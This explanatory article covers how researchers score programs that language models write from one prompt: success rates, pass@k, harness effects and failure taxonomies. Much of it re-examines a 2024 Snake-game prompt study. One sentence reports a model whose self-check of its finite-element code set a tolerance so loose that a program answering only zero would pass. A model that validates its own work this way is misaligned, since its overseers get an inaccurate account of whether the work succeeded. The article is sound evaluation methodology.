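# Scoring code that language models write from a single prompt: graded prompts, success rates and types of failure

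## What it means to score a program written from one prompt

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Source code is text, so a model can also write a program when a user types a request such as "write a Snake game in Python". To measure how often these programs work, researchers give the model a set of prompts that range from vague to detailed or from easy to hard, run the programs it returns, count the successes and sort the failures into types. A small 2024 study did this with four prompts for Snake. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, contain hundreds of them.

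A result like "60% one-shot" depends heavily on how the researchers set up the test, and the phrase itself is ambiguous.

### Two meanings of "one-shot"

In discussions of whole programs, a one-shot prompt is a single request to the model, with no follow-up message from the user. *VideoVIBE* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of faults in generated websites, uses the phrase to mean that the model builds a complete application from one specification and nobody corrects it along the way.

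In machine-learning papers, "one-shot" often refers to the number of examples in the prompt, not the number of attempts. Google's prompting guide, which *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation* (2026) quotes, defines a one-shot prompt as one that contains a single example for the model to imitate. A zero-shot prompt contains none. *PROBE* (2026), a benchmark of contest-style problems in five programming languages, reports "1-shot" results in this sense. The example made little difference, improving results by no more than about one percentage point in any language, probably because the basic prompt already described the input and output formats in detail.

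The two vocabularies collide in practice. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026), which tests models on a specialised business programming language, runs the same tasks with no worked example and with two. If one counts attempts, both versions are one-shot prompts. (Getting to zero examples took some care, because the default prompt in its codebase included a syntax sample in every call.)

### One completion, or one prompt and many steps

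A bigger ambiguity than the one about worked examples is whether the model can run and revise its code before submitting it. The model may have to answer in a single completion, which is one uninterrupted output. Or it may work inside a harness, the software around a model that lets it write files, run code, read the error messages and try again. The user sends one message in both cases, and published "one-shot" scores mix the two.

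*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) uses "one-shot setting" for a procedure in which a program that crashes or fails to compile goes back to the model with the error message, for up to five generations in all. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), "single-shot" means that a coding assistant gets every requirement in one very large prompt and then works alone for up to 2,000 steps. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), it means one prompt and one generation. Comparing scores from the three papers would therefore be nearly meaningless.

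Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, compared single completions with attempts made in a harness. They took 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a numerical method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and stretch, and gave six models five attempts at each task as single completions and five in each of two harnesses. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in 32.9% of its single completions, 65.9% of its attempts in a minimal harness that could run Python and submit, and 44.7% in OpenHands, a general-purpose harness with many more tools. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found a similarly large difference on an exam in office software, where GPT-5.5 scored 32.6 points higher in the Codex harness than in a single turn.

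A harness can also lower the score. Kimi K3 solved one of the finite element tasks in all five single completions but in none of its five OpenHands runs, which all used up their token budgets before submitting anything. GPT-5.6 Luna also fell from five successes to zero on a different task, although it submitted a program every time.

The ability to run code and see the result probably accounts for much of the gain. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* had models write programs that cooperate with other agents. The first program submitted from a harness, before any evaluation feedback, beat single completions in only eight of 30 comparisons. After the models revised their programs using feedback, the revised programs beat single completions in 25 of 30.

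So a score from a harness applies to the model and harness together. It also applies to a particular date because, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out, developers update harnesses much faster than they retrain models, and an update can change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same. The best practice is to run the same requests with and without the harness and report both results, as Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) do for 1,000 web-page requests in *Cookie-Bench*.

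Scorers also need to keep track of follow-up messages from the user. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) scores each of 14 required features with a 3 if it worked at once, a 2 if it worked after one message describing the fault, and a 1 if it never worked. Only the 3s count as one-shot successes.

### More detail, or a harder task

Researchers grade prompts on two different scales. With prompt levels, the task stays the same and the prompt explains more of it, from "make Snake" to "make Snake with these controls" to a full description of the rules. Difficulty tiers use the same style of prompt for increasingly hard programs. More detail usually raises the success rate and a harder tier usually lowers it, so "level 3" is hard to interpret without knowing which scale it is on.

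The amount of detail in a prompt can have a large effect on scores. *RESTestBench* (2026) had models write tests for web services from precise and vague versions of the same requirements. Scores were typically 26 to 40 points lower with the vague wording, and the strongest models, some of which had scored above 80% with the precise wording, fell to between 49% and 54%.

A prompt's length is a poor guide to how much detail it gives, though. In *The danger of glamourizing one shots*, the programmer Scott Hanselman (2026) suggests asking a model for Minecraft without using the word "Minecraft". The name of a famous game replaces pages of specification because the model was trained on many descriptions of the game. A five-word prompt for Snake therefore gives far more detail than a five-word prompt for an unknown game.

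The two scales can also change together. One plate-bending task in the finite element study has three versions that ask for the same function, with prompts that supply all five helper functions, one of them, or none. As the prompt gives less detail, the model must write more code, so a lower score could result from either change.

### Why one attempt is not enough

At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The temperature setting controls how often it draws an unlikely token. Two runs of the same prompt may therefore differ by a variable name or, as Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pass@k*, by the whole algorithm. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, used temperature zero for most of their models and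 took one answer per problem. This takes little compute and is repeatable, but it cannot show how often the model would succeed on a given problem over repeated attempts.

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of independent attempts that succeed. If a model gets the same prompt 20 times and 9 of the programs work, the success rate is 45%. With so few attempts, the model's true rate could well be higher or lower. By the Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 26% to 66%. With 90 successes in 200 attempts, the rate is still 45%, but the interval narrows to 38% to 52%. With 20 successes in 20 attempts, the interval still extends down to 84%.

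A rival model with 12 successes in 20 would have a higher success rate, 60%, but those figures would not be enough to show that it was better. Single runs are even less reliable. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on speeding up existing programs, did not rank some agents on its first version because they had run only once per task, which was too little to order agents a few points apart.

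Benchmark results are also uncertain because a different set of tasks might have favored a different model. One way to estimate this uncertainty is the bootstrap. *AAAWorld* (2026), a benchmark of games that players rate, resamples its tasks at random 4,000 times, recomputes the ranking score each time, and reports the range that covers 95% of the results.

Many papers report a different number, pass@k: the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. It became standard through HumanEval, a set of Python problems that Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, published together with the formula. For n samples of which c are correct,

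pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The bottom of the fraction counts every possible group of k samples. The top counts the groups in which every sample is wrong. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random group contains no working program, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that it contains at least one. To score a whole benchmark, researchers average the result over its problems.

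With n = 20 and c = 9, pass@1 is 1 − 11/20, or 45%, the same as the success rate. For pass@5, C(11, 5) is 462 and C(20, 5) is 15,504, so the chance that all five samples fail is 3% and pass@5 is 97%. The simpler estimate, 1 − 0.55⁵, gives 95%, but Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

The same 20 programs give a pass@1 of 45% and a pass@5 of 97%. Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on whether the user can tell which programs work. Pass@5 describes a user who generates five programs and has a reliable test to pick one that works, while pass@1 describes a user who asks once and has no tests. In the original paper, Codex, OpenAI's 2021 code model, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

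Someone who needs the program to work every time wants an even stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). For the 20 programs above and k = 5, it is 0.8%. Hamdi and colleagues report both this measure and pass@k for k = 3. In their minimal harness, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three.

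All of this assumes that n is the number of independent attempts. Jiang and colleagues warn against using the number of unit tests instead. With that substitution, a single program that passes 4 of its 10 tests gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although both programs are wrong.

### Deciding whether a program works

Early work on generated code often compared its text with a reference solution. This fails because countless different programs can do the same job. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. Execution grading instead runs the program against tests, which are usually hidden from the model. The program must usually pass all of them. Requiring every test to pass can lower scores substantially. When Jiang and colleagues ran a coding agent on five bug-fixing tasks, its patches passed 80%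 of the hidden tests on average but fully solved only one task.

Some qualities of a program are hard to put in a test. *Cookie-Bench* includes a request for a Super Mario game, and its automated judge gave one result a high score on first inspection because all the mechanics were there. Playing the game showed that Mario's jump was too short to clear the gap. Human review, in which a person reads, runs or plays the program, catches faults like this but is slow. Reviewers also disagree, so *AAAWorld* collects at least ten ratings for every version of a game it scores.

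A grader can accept a wrong program, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false fail. When GPT-5.6 Luna checked its own work in the finite element study, it allowed an error larger than the movement it was meant to calculate, so a program that always answered "zero" would have passed. Jadhav and colleagues asked models to return code inside JSON, a structured data format, and found that the line breaks came back doubly encoded. Without a repair step in the grading software, nearly every program would have failed, whatever its quality.

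False passes raise a score and false fails lower it, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. They can also change how models rank, because one model may wrap its code in an awkward format far more often than another.

### How researchers sort the failures

A success rate doesn't show what went wrong, so researchers build a failure taxonomy, a set of categories with rules for assigning failed programs to them. Usually two or more people independently label a sample of failures, compare their labels, discuss the differences and rewrite the rules until they can apply them consistently.

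*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) covers 86,726 programs that would not compile or that crashed, too many to read. The researchers sampled 300 of each kind, 75 for each of four programming languages. Two experts labelled the samples separately, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The researchers had started with an earlier team's categories, which did not fit. They dropped "syntax error" because it overlapped with narrower labels, added "missing import" because it came up repeatedly, and created an "other" category for the rest. They then checked a language model's labels against the human ones and used the model to label the full collection.

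Labellers will agree on some cases by chance, particularly when one category is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this: κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ the share expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two experts reached about 0.62 on the crashes, which researchers conventionally call substantial, though the experts still labelled many programs differently. For compilation errors, where one program could have several labels, they used the Jaccard index and got about 0.8. This index is the number of labels both experts chose divided by the number either chose.

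Language models now do some of the initial labelling, and they disagree too. Hamdi and colleagues wrote their rules after reading more than 20 failed runs and refined them wherever two trial judges disagreed. Three models then applied the rules to 249 failures. All three chose the same set of labels for 104, and a fourth model decided the other 145.

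## The Snake study of 2024: four prompts, twenty runs each, three types of failure

In the arcade game Snake, the player steers a line of blocks around a board. The snake gets longer with every dot it eats, and the game ends when its head hits a wall or its own body. A basic version takes about 100 lines of Python. In *Advancing GenAI Assisted Programming*, Yang, Li and Li (2024) used the game to test their expectation that a more detailed prompt would produce a better program. They tried GPT-4 from OpenAI and GLM-4, which the Chinese company Zhipu had released in January 2024. The shortest prompt worked best with both models.

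The experiment is small enough to recheck by hand. The raw counts support the paper's main result, but several of its other conclusions look much weaker.

### Four prompts for one game

The level 1 prompt is eight words long: "Generate code for a snake game in python." Level 2 adds about 40 words, which say that the snake never stops moving, that it grows when it eats a dot, and that the player loses when the snake's head touches the edge of the screen or its own body.

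Level 3 repeats the level 2 text and adds two requirements. The code must follow the SOLID principles, five guidelines for organising object-oriented programs so they are easy to change, and the game must offer a restart page when the player loses.

Level 4 also repeats the level 2 text but drops both of those demands. It lists the functions the program should contain: one to read the player's input and turn the snake, one to place a dot where the snake isn't, one to lengthen the snake and replace the dot it has eaten, and one to detect collisions and stop the game. The prompt is about 140 words long and is close to an outline of the finished program.

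Yang and colleagues present the four levels as steps of increasing complexity, but the steps are of different kinds. Level 2 describes the same game in more detail. Level 3 also makes the task harder by asking for a more demanding program. Level 4 returns to the level 2 game and tells the model how to divide up the code. A difference in results between levels 3 and 4 is therefore hard to interpret, because both the task and the instructions change.

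### How the researchers ran and graded the programs

For each run, the researchers opened a new conversation, entered the prompt, ran the code in Python and recorded the result. They then sent two follow-up messages, running the new program and recording the result after each. They did 20 runs per prompt, which gives 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 outcomes for each model. Only 80 of these are one-shot results, the 20 first attempts at each level.

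A program passed if it ran and followed all the rules of Snake. Otherwise it received one of three labels:

- **Type 1, incomplete output.** The code has blanks for the user to fill in, arrives in several separate boxes, or is missing altogether.
- **Type 2, no game window.** The code looks complete, but a programming error prevents the game from opening.
- **Type 3, broken rules.** The game opens but plays wrongly. For example, it carries on after the snake hits a wall.

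A user would notice the first type of failure on reading the response, the second on running the code, and the third on playing the game. Assigning the labels doesn't require understanding the code, which suits a study aimed at beginners.

Running each prompt in 20 fresh conversations was also a good choice, and it matches the advice in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to testing coding systems.

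### First attempts

The paper reports success rates as percentages of 20 runs, so the number of working programs is easy to calculate. The table adds 95% Wilson intervals.

| Prompt | GPT-4 passes | GPT-4 success rate | GLM-4 passes | GLM-4 success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1: bare request | 18 of 20 | 90% (70–97%) | 18 of 20 | 90% (70–97%) |
| Level 2: rules added | 14 of 20 | 70% (48–85%) | 6 of 20 | 30% (15–52%) |
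| Level 3: SOLID code and restart page | 9 of 20 | 45% (26–66%) | 7 of 20 | 35% (18–57%) |
| Level 4: list of functions | 9 of 20 | 45% (26–66%) | 9 of 20 | 45% (26–66%) |

Both models' success rates start at 90% and end at 45%. GPT-4's rate falls until level 3 and then stays flat, while GLM-4's drops sharply as soon as the prompt spells out the rules and then gradually rises. Yang and colleagues describe both as an overall decline with complexity, which is a fair description of GPT-4 but a poor one of GLM-4.

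### What twenty runs can support

The intervals in the table are wide, so some of these differences could be luck. Fisher's exact test is one way to check. For example, GPT-4 failed 13 of its 40 runs across levels 1 and 4, with 2 failures at one level and 11 at the other. If the prompt made no difference, the 13 failures would have fallen at random into the two groups of 20 runs. The test calculates how often a random split would be at least as uneven as the real one.

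The chance that level 1 would get two failures or fewer is

[C(20, 0) × C(20, 13) + C(20, 1) × C(20, 12) + C(20, 2) × C(20, 11)] / C(40, 13)

or about 0.29%. An equally uneven split in the other direction is just as likely, so the total is about 0.6%, or p = 0.006. Each model has six possible pairs of levels, and anyone who looks at six pairs has six chances to find a fluke. Multiplying the p-value by six, the usual crude correction, still leaves it at 0.034. So the gap between the eight-word prompt and the longest prompt is probably real, and since GLM-4 had the same 18 and 9 passes, the same calculation applies to it.

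GPT-4's smaller drops, from 18 passes to 14 (p = 0.24) and from 14 to 9 (p = 0.20), could each be chance, so it is unclear from these runs whether its success rate declines steadily with each addition or falls once somewhere in the middle. GLM-4's drop from 18 to 6 is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0002), but its rise from 6 to 9 over the next two levels easily could be (p = 0.51).

Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 slightly outperformed GLM-4. On first attempts, GPT-4 passed 50 of 80 runs and GLM-4 passed 40 of 80 (p = 0.15). Eight of the ten extra passes came from level 2, where GPT-4 passed 14 of 20 runs and GLM-4 passed 6. The p-value for level 2 is 0.026, or about 0.10 after correction for the four levels. Yang and colleagues also advise that the difference hardly matters to an average user, which seems about right.

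More runs would narrow the intervals, but the study would still have only one game and one wording per level. Even 2,000 runs of the level 2 prompt would show only how well that particular paragraph works, and the paragraph has some oddities. It calls the snake "unstoppable", apparently to mean that it keeps moving, but the word could also mean that nothing can stop the snake, which would contradict the rule about walls. Every prompt from level 2 up contains the word. Testing three or four paraphrases per level would have shown whether the results depended on such wording choices.

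### How GPT-4's programs failed

The paper also tabulates GPT-4's failure types, giving each as a percentage of the failures at that level. These percentages are easy to misread, because 100% at level 1 means two programs and 64% at level 4 means seven. In counts, the first attempts look like this:

| GPT-4, first attempts | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 18 | 14 | 9 | 9 |
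| Incomplete output (type 1) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| No game window (type 2) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Broken rules (type 3) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Incomplete responses were about equally common at the first three levels of prompt complexity, with counts of 2, 3 and 3, and there were none at the fourth. Their share of failures fell from 100% to 50% to 27% to 0%, but the decline over the first three levels came from an increase in other failures. Yang and colleagues rely on these percentages when they write that incomplete output becomes less common as prompts grow more complex, and that detailed prompts may therefore encourage the model to deliver complete code.

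The drop to zero at level 4 is weak evidence too, since comparing three incomplete responses in 20 runs with none gives p = 0.23. With the follow-up messages included, GPT-4 produced 8, 13, 13 and 4 incomplete responses at levels 1 to 4, out of 60 outcomes per level, which is not a steady fall. Level 4 does have the fewest, and a prompt that lists the necessary functions could plausibly discourage a model from leaving them blank.

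The complete programs show a clearer pattern. All 18 worked at level 1, 14 of 17 at level 2, 9 of 17 at level 3 and 9 of 20 at level 4. Yang and colleagues mention a subtle rise in broken rules, which peak at level 3. They don't comment on the programs that failed to open a window, which rose from none at level 1 to a high of seven at level 4 (p = 0.008), where the prompt came closest to describing the code.

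One possible reason is the choice of library. Not every prompt specified Pygame, a popular Python library for writing games, and Yang and colleagues noticed that GLM-4's working games relied on it. GPT-4 also used other libraries, particularly at levels 3 and 4, including Turtle, a simple drawing tool that comes with Python. Programs using these other libraries succeeded less often. The paper has no counts by library, so how much of the decline this explains is unknown.

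### Which failures count as incomplete

GLM-4 often stopped a few lines before the end of a program, without an error message or an offer to continue. Yang and colleagues classified these programs as type 2, no game window, because the model had presented the code as finished. But the programs surely also fit type 1, which they define as incomplete output. Later in the paper, they describe GLM-4's type 2 failures as code that tends to be incomplete.

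The confusion arises because type 1 describes the text of the response and type 2 describes what happens when someone runs it, so a truncated program fits both. The researchers could have avoided this by having graders check for missing code first and run the program only if none was missing.

The label given to a truncated program doesn't affect GLM-4's success rate, since the program fails either way. But a longer output limit might fix truncation, while fixing programming errors requires a model that is better at programming. Yang and colleagues suggest that GLM-4 could catch up with GPT-4, or even overtake it in places, if it had fewer type 2 failures. The paper doesn't break down GLM-4's failures, so it is unclear how many of these were truncations and how easy they would be to reduce.

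Counting split code as a failure assumes that the user is a beginner, who may not realise that three boxes of code belong in one file. A programmer would paste them together in seconds. Assuming that every incomplete GPT-4 response would have worked after a little patching, which is certainly too generous, the model's passes would rise from 18, 14, 9 and 9 to 20, 17, 12 and 9. The decline would be even steeper, so the main result doesn't depend on this rule. The level 2 success rate does, since it could be anything from 70% to 85%.

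The prompts could also have asked for a single block of code. In *ChatGPT's Response to Context in Coding Prompts*, an informal experiment on OpenAI's developer forum, a user put the same Snake request into several contexts and got the best games after adding an instruction to answer only in code blocks. The user posted no success rates, so this is only weak evidence.

### The 24-hour cluster

Yang and colleagues noticed that incomplete output was concentrated in the level 2 tests, which they ran within 24 hours. GPT-4 was splitting its code over several boxes and leaving some lines outside them. They did not see this in later tests and suspected that OpenAI had temporarily changed the model.

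Here, too, the counts give a different picture from the percentages. Levels 2 and 3 each had 3, 6 and 4 incomplete responses over their three messages. The cluster at level 2 stands out in the paper because that level had only 25 failures in all, against 41 at level 3, so its 13 incomplete responses made up a larger share. The kind of incompleteness may still have changed between the levels, as the researchers remember it, but the number of incomplete responses was the same.

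Their suspicion points to a more serious problem with the schedule. If each level had its own day, as the paper's description suggests, a temporary change to the model would look exactly like an effect of the prompt. A low score at level 3 could mean a worse prompt or worse service that day. Running the 80 conversations in random order would have spread any such change across all four levels without adding any runs.

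### Rules that the paper leaves open

To pass, a program had to implement "all the rules" of Snake, but the paper contains no checklist of those rules. The omission matters because even a game this simple has many details to settle. *Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 15 games, takes several pages to specify Snake. Under its rules, for example, the snake may not reverse direction, and its head may enter the square that its tail is just leaving unless the snake has eaten a dot on that move.

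A grader who plays for a minute or two will probably miss some of these details. For example, a program might drop each new dot on a random square without checking whether the snake is already there. On a board of 30 by 30 squares, with a snake that starts three squares long, a player who eats ten dots has only about a 9% chance of seeing a dot land on the snake. Otherwise, the program would look correct and the grader would wrongly pass it. Level 4 is the only prompt that explicitly asks for this check.

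The level 1 prompt doesn't mention walls either. In some versions of Snake, the snake can leave the board on one side and return on the other, and a reply in the forum thread describes a GPT-4 Turbo program that worked this way. Yang and colleagues give a game that continues after the snake hits a wall as their example of broken rules. If they applied that standard at level 1, they would have failed programs for violating a rule that the prompt never stated; otherwise, the level was easier to pass. None of GPT-4's first attempts at level 1 had broken rules, which could mean that the grading was lenient or that the model always wrote solid walls.

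Level 3 has the reverse problem, because its prompt asks for the SOLID principles and a restart page, which the pass rule doesn't mention. It is unclear whether a game without a restart page counted as a failure. If it did, some of level 3's six rule-breaking programs may have been good games of Snake. If it didn't, the extra sentence could only hurt the success rate, since it added demands that didn't count toward passing. Someone would also have to read the code to check whether it follows the SOLID principles, because running the game can't show that.

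The procedure also has no second grader, so there is no way to tell how often two people would have disagreed about these cases.

### Why the shortest prompt might have won

Yang and colleagues suggest that simple prompts use fewer tokens, which leaves the model more computational power for writing the program. This is unlikely to be the reason, because a language model runs the same network for each new token and does not divide a fixed amount of computation between reading the prompt and writing the answer. The longest prompt is also only about 140 words, and GLM-4 did slightly better with it than with the 49-word prompt.

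A more likely explanation is that, as in Hanselman's Minecraft example, the name of the game already gives the model most of the information it needs. Further instructions add little and may push the model away from the version it has learned best. This would explain why GPT-4 turned to less reliable libraries at the higher levels. The finding would then apply only to famous programs. Later studies have often found that more detail helps, as Cai and colleagues did for their altered version of Snake.

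The researchers do not test this explanation, and the data can't separate it from the others. The longer prompts also gave the model more rules to break, more functions to connect and, at level 3, a programming style too elaborate for a 100-line game. Running the same four levels on a newly invented game would test this explanation.

### Why the later success rates are not repair rates

One stated aim of the study was to measure how well the models debug their own code. Debugging efficiency was second among its four ranked criteria, after the success rate and ahead of readable code and rich features. The results include numbers only for the success rate.

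After a failure, the researchers gave the model the error message, or simply said that the program had not worked, and asked for a correction. After a success, they asked for a program that took a different approach. Both kinds of second program went into the same average, so the study cannot give separate numbers for debugging.

GPT-4's results at level 4 illustrate the problem. It failed 11 of its 20 first attempts, and 7 of its 20 second programs worked, which gives the published figure of 35%. That figure would be the same if all seven came from conversations that began with a failure, in which case GPT-4 repaired 64% of its broken games, or from the nine that began with a success, in which case it repaired none.

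At level 1, nearly every conversation began with a working game, so the second success rate mostly measures how well the models can do the job another way. GPT-4 fell from 90% to 50%. GLM-4 fell from 90% to 10%, so its alternative failed in at least 16 of the 18 conversations where it had first written a working game.

Yang and colleagues attributed GLM-4's many incomplete responses at this point to vague wording, since the level 1 prompt and the follow-up messages give little detail. But the equally vague first message had produced 18 working games. The request for a different approach is a more likely cause, because it rules out the solution the model is most likely to get right.

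For the same reason, the averages over all three messages are not one-shot success rates. The paper compares an average of 65% for GPT-4 at level 1 with about 42% at level 4. These figures blend first attempts, repairs and alternatives in proportions that differ from level to level. (They also hide the fact that level 3, at 32%, did worse than level 4.)

### The confirmation round and the speed claim

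Yang and colleagues also recommend a "confirmation round", in which the user asks "Do you know the classic arcade game Snake?" and lets the model answer before asking for code. They report that this significantly raised the one-shot success rate, and they include the advice in both the abstract and the conclusion. They don't give a success rate or number of runs for it, or say which model or prompt level they used.

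If they tried it with the level 1 prompt, 20 runs could hardly have shown an improvement, because the success rate was already 90%. Even 20 successes out of 20 would not differ significantly from 18 out of 20 (p = 0.49). The other levels had more room for improvement. At any level, the result would no longer be one-shot, since the user sends two messages.

The researchers connect the effect to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out reasoning steps before its answer. Asking a model whether it knows a game is not a request for reasoning steps, though the model may well summarize the rules in its reply. In that case, the confirmation round would work by giving the model more text about Snake, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that shorter prompts succeed because they contain less text.

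The paper estimates that GPT-4 and GLM-4 increase coding speed 30 to 100-fold, a figure that comes from dividing two rough estimates. According to an answer on Quora, a productive Google engineer writes 100 to 150 lines a day, which works out at 12 to 20 lines an hour. With either model, a user can have a 100-line Snake game in 5 to 10 minutes, or 600 to 1,200 lines an hour. Yang and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and concede that it ignores code quality. It also compares a day of an engineer's work, which includes design, testing and review, with the time to get a small program that many people have already written.

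A workshop in February 2024 gave slightly better evidence of usefulness. Most of the 19 participants had never programmed. After a 30-minute introduction, they spent 90 minutes building games in groups, including Breakout and Tetris, and the organisers observed that beginners could get a working Snake game in about five minutes. This is reasonable evidence that people without training can use these prompts, but with no count of failed attempts and no comparison group, it can't show that these prompts work better than any others.

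### The study's limits and its age

Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limitations. They designed the prompts for beginners and independent developers, and expect them to be less useful to engineers at large companies, who have strict standards and existing code. They tested only Python. They chose the prompts themselves, so the selection may favour some kinds of task and neglect unusual cases. They note that judging code quality properly would take detailed human review, and that their results could soon be out of date because companies keep updating the models.

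That last warning has come true, and the Snake study's success rates are now out of date and hard to reproduce. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company's list of models it is retiring, includes four versions of GPT-4 that date from before the study. Yang and colleagues don't identify which version they used. OpenAI shut down three of the four in March 2026 and scheduled the fourth to shut down on October 23, 2026. By November, OpenAI was preparing to retire GPT-5. Zhipu has moved to newer models as well, and released GLM-5.4 that same month, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026).

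Snake is still used as a test, with changes that make it harder to answer from memory. In Cai and colleagues' version, the snake can leave through the top or bottom of the board and reappear on the opposite side, but it dies if it hits the left or right wall. Their results also suggest that type 3 failures still occur in models newer than those of 2024. Across the 15 games, 14 such models produced 630 projects, writing each in four stages with reasoning switched off and no chance to run the code. Of these projects, 387 passed every check for starting, running and closing properly, but 87 of those still scored below 60 out of 100 for following the game's specification.

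## How the detail in a prompt changes the score

In the Snake study, the eight-word prompt gave the best results. Most experiments with graded prompts find instead that more detail raises the score, at least up to a point. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the researchers added to their prompts and whether they kept the tests the same.

### PartialOrderEval: 41 prompts for each problem

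Language models often do well on general coding benchmarks but badly on specialised ones, such as tests of parallel programming. The models may lack the specialised knowledge, or the prompts may leave out too much detail. To find out which, *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025) introduces PartialOrderEval, a method that rewrites every problem as a set of prompts ranging from no description to a very detailed one.

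They applied it to the 164 Python problems of HumanEval and to two parts of ParEval, a benchmark of scientific code, with 60 C++ problems in each part. The serial problems require ordinary programs, while the OpenMP problems require programs that divide their work among several processor cores.

Each prompt has a description in English, which is the only part that changes, and a signature, which is the line of code that gives the function's name and input types. It may also include helper code. In one ParEval problem, for example, the task is to compute the running totals of a list, so that 1, 7, 4 becomes 1, 8, 12, and the function in the signature is called `prefixSum`.

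The researchers built the prompts for each problem in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 received the original prompt and a correct solution, and described the solution step by step. The researchers made sure that the description didn't contain the complete code.
2. They checked these full prompts with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open-weight coding model, which had to reach a pass@1 of at least 0.8. They edited or regenerated the prompts for 6 serial and 19 OpenMP problems that fell short.
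3. They deleted the description to make the emptiest prompt, which contains only the signature and any helper code.
4. They made 39 prompts in between. Seven are summaries of the full prompt, with limits from 10 to 200 words. Sixteen keep a random 20% to 80% of its paragraphs, and another sixteen delete a continuous block of its sentences.

The word limit, or the share of the text that remains, measures how detailed a prompt is. The order is partial because some pairs of prompts have no ranking. For instance, two random selections of 40% of the paragraphs count as equally detailed, even if one contains everything important. The empty prompt ranks below all the others and the full prompt above them.

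The experiment then tests whether more detail ever lowers the model's pass rate. If it doesn't, the expected pass rate with prompt p₁ should be no higher than with prompt p₂ whenever p₁ ranks below p₂. Zi and colleagues conclude that this generally holds.

The 0.8 threshold is less strict than it appears. By the researchers' definition, every model under evaluation should reach it, but they checked only Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and gave the same prompts to seven other models. Even Qwen2.5-Coder-14B later solved only 86.0% of HumanEval with the full prompts, failing 23 problems.

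### How much the extra detail raised scores

The eight models are open-weight models from 2024, far behind today's best. Each gave one answer per problem at temperature zero. With the benchmarks' original prompts, their pass@1 was:

| Model | HumanEval | ParEval serial | ParEval OpenMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 65.9% | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 76.2% | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.4% | 81.7% | 51.7% |
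| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 86.6% | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.5% | 28.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.6% | 46.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.4% | 75.0% | 53.3% |

On HumanEval, a little detail in the prompt raises the score a lot. The 14B Qwen model solved 28.0% of the problems from the signature alone, 79.9% with a summary of up to 50 words, and 86.0% with either a summary of up to 100 words or the full prompt. It scored about the same with the original prompts, so those already contained nearly all the detail it could use.

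ParEval scores rose more slowly but by more overall. On the serial problems, the same model scored 86.7% with 75 words, 90.0% with 150 and 98.3% with the full prompt. On the OpenMP problems, it scored 48.3% with the signature alone, 80.0% with 200 words and 96.7% with the full prompt. That last score was 30 points higher than with the original prompts.

Larger models did better than smaller ones at every level of detail, and the gap was wider on the harder problems. When the prompt kept 80% of its paragraphs, the 14B Qwen model beat the 1.5B one by 16 points on HumanEval, 30 on the serial problems and 34 on the OpenMP problems.

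The one exception to the rise was the 14B model on HumanEval, which solved 92.1% of the problems with 200-word summaries but 86.0% with the full prompts. Zi and colleagues suggest that very long prompts may contain distracting repetition. The drop is ten problems, with one attempt at each, so some of it could be chance.

Word count is also a crude measure of detail. The 14B model did better on HumanEval with a 50-word summary (79.9%) than with 80% of the full prompt's paragraphs (74.7%). A short description that covers everything seems more useful than a long one that leaves something out.

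The results don't show whether the models lacked knowledge or the original prompts lacked detail, because the full prompts describe a correct solution and so supply both. For example, a 25-word summary for the running-totals problem describes dividing the input into chunks, computing local sums and then adjusting them. A model that knew nothing about parallel running totals could take the method from this summary and would only have to turn it into code. The researchers had also reworked 25 of the 120 ParEval prompts so that the 14B Qwen model would pass, which helps explain why its final scores are close to 100%.

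### Which kinds of detail helped

To see what the longer prompts contained, Zi and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 draft a list of themes and Claude Sonnet 4 label every summary with the themes it contained. Nearly all the summaries stated the goal, even at 10 words. As the word limit rose, many more described the inputs and outputs, the core behaviour, the edge cases and the steps of an implementation. Mentions of particular algorithms and data structures increased less.

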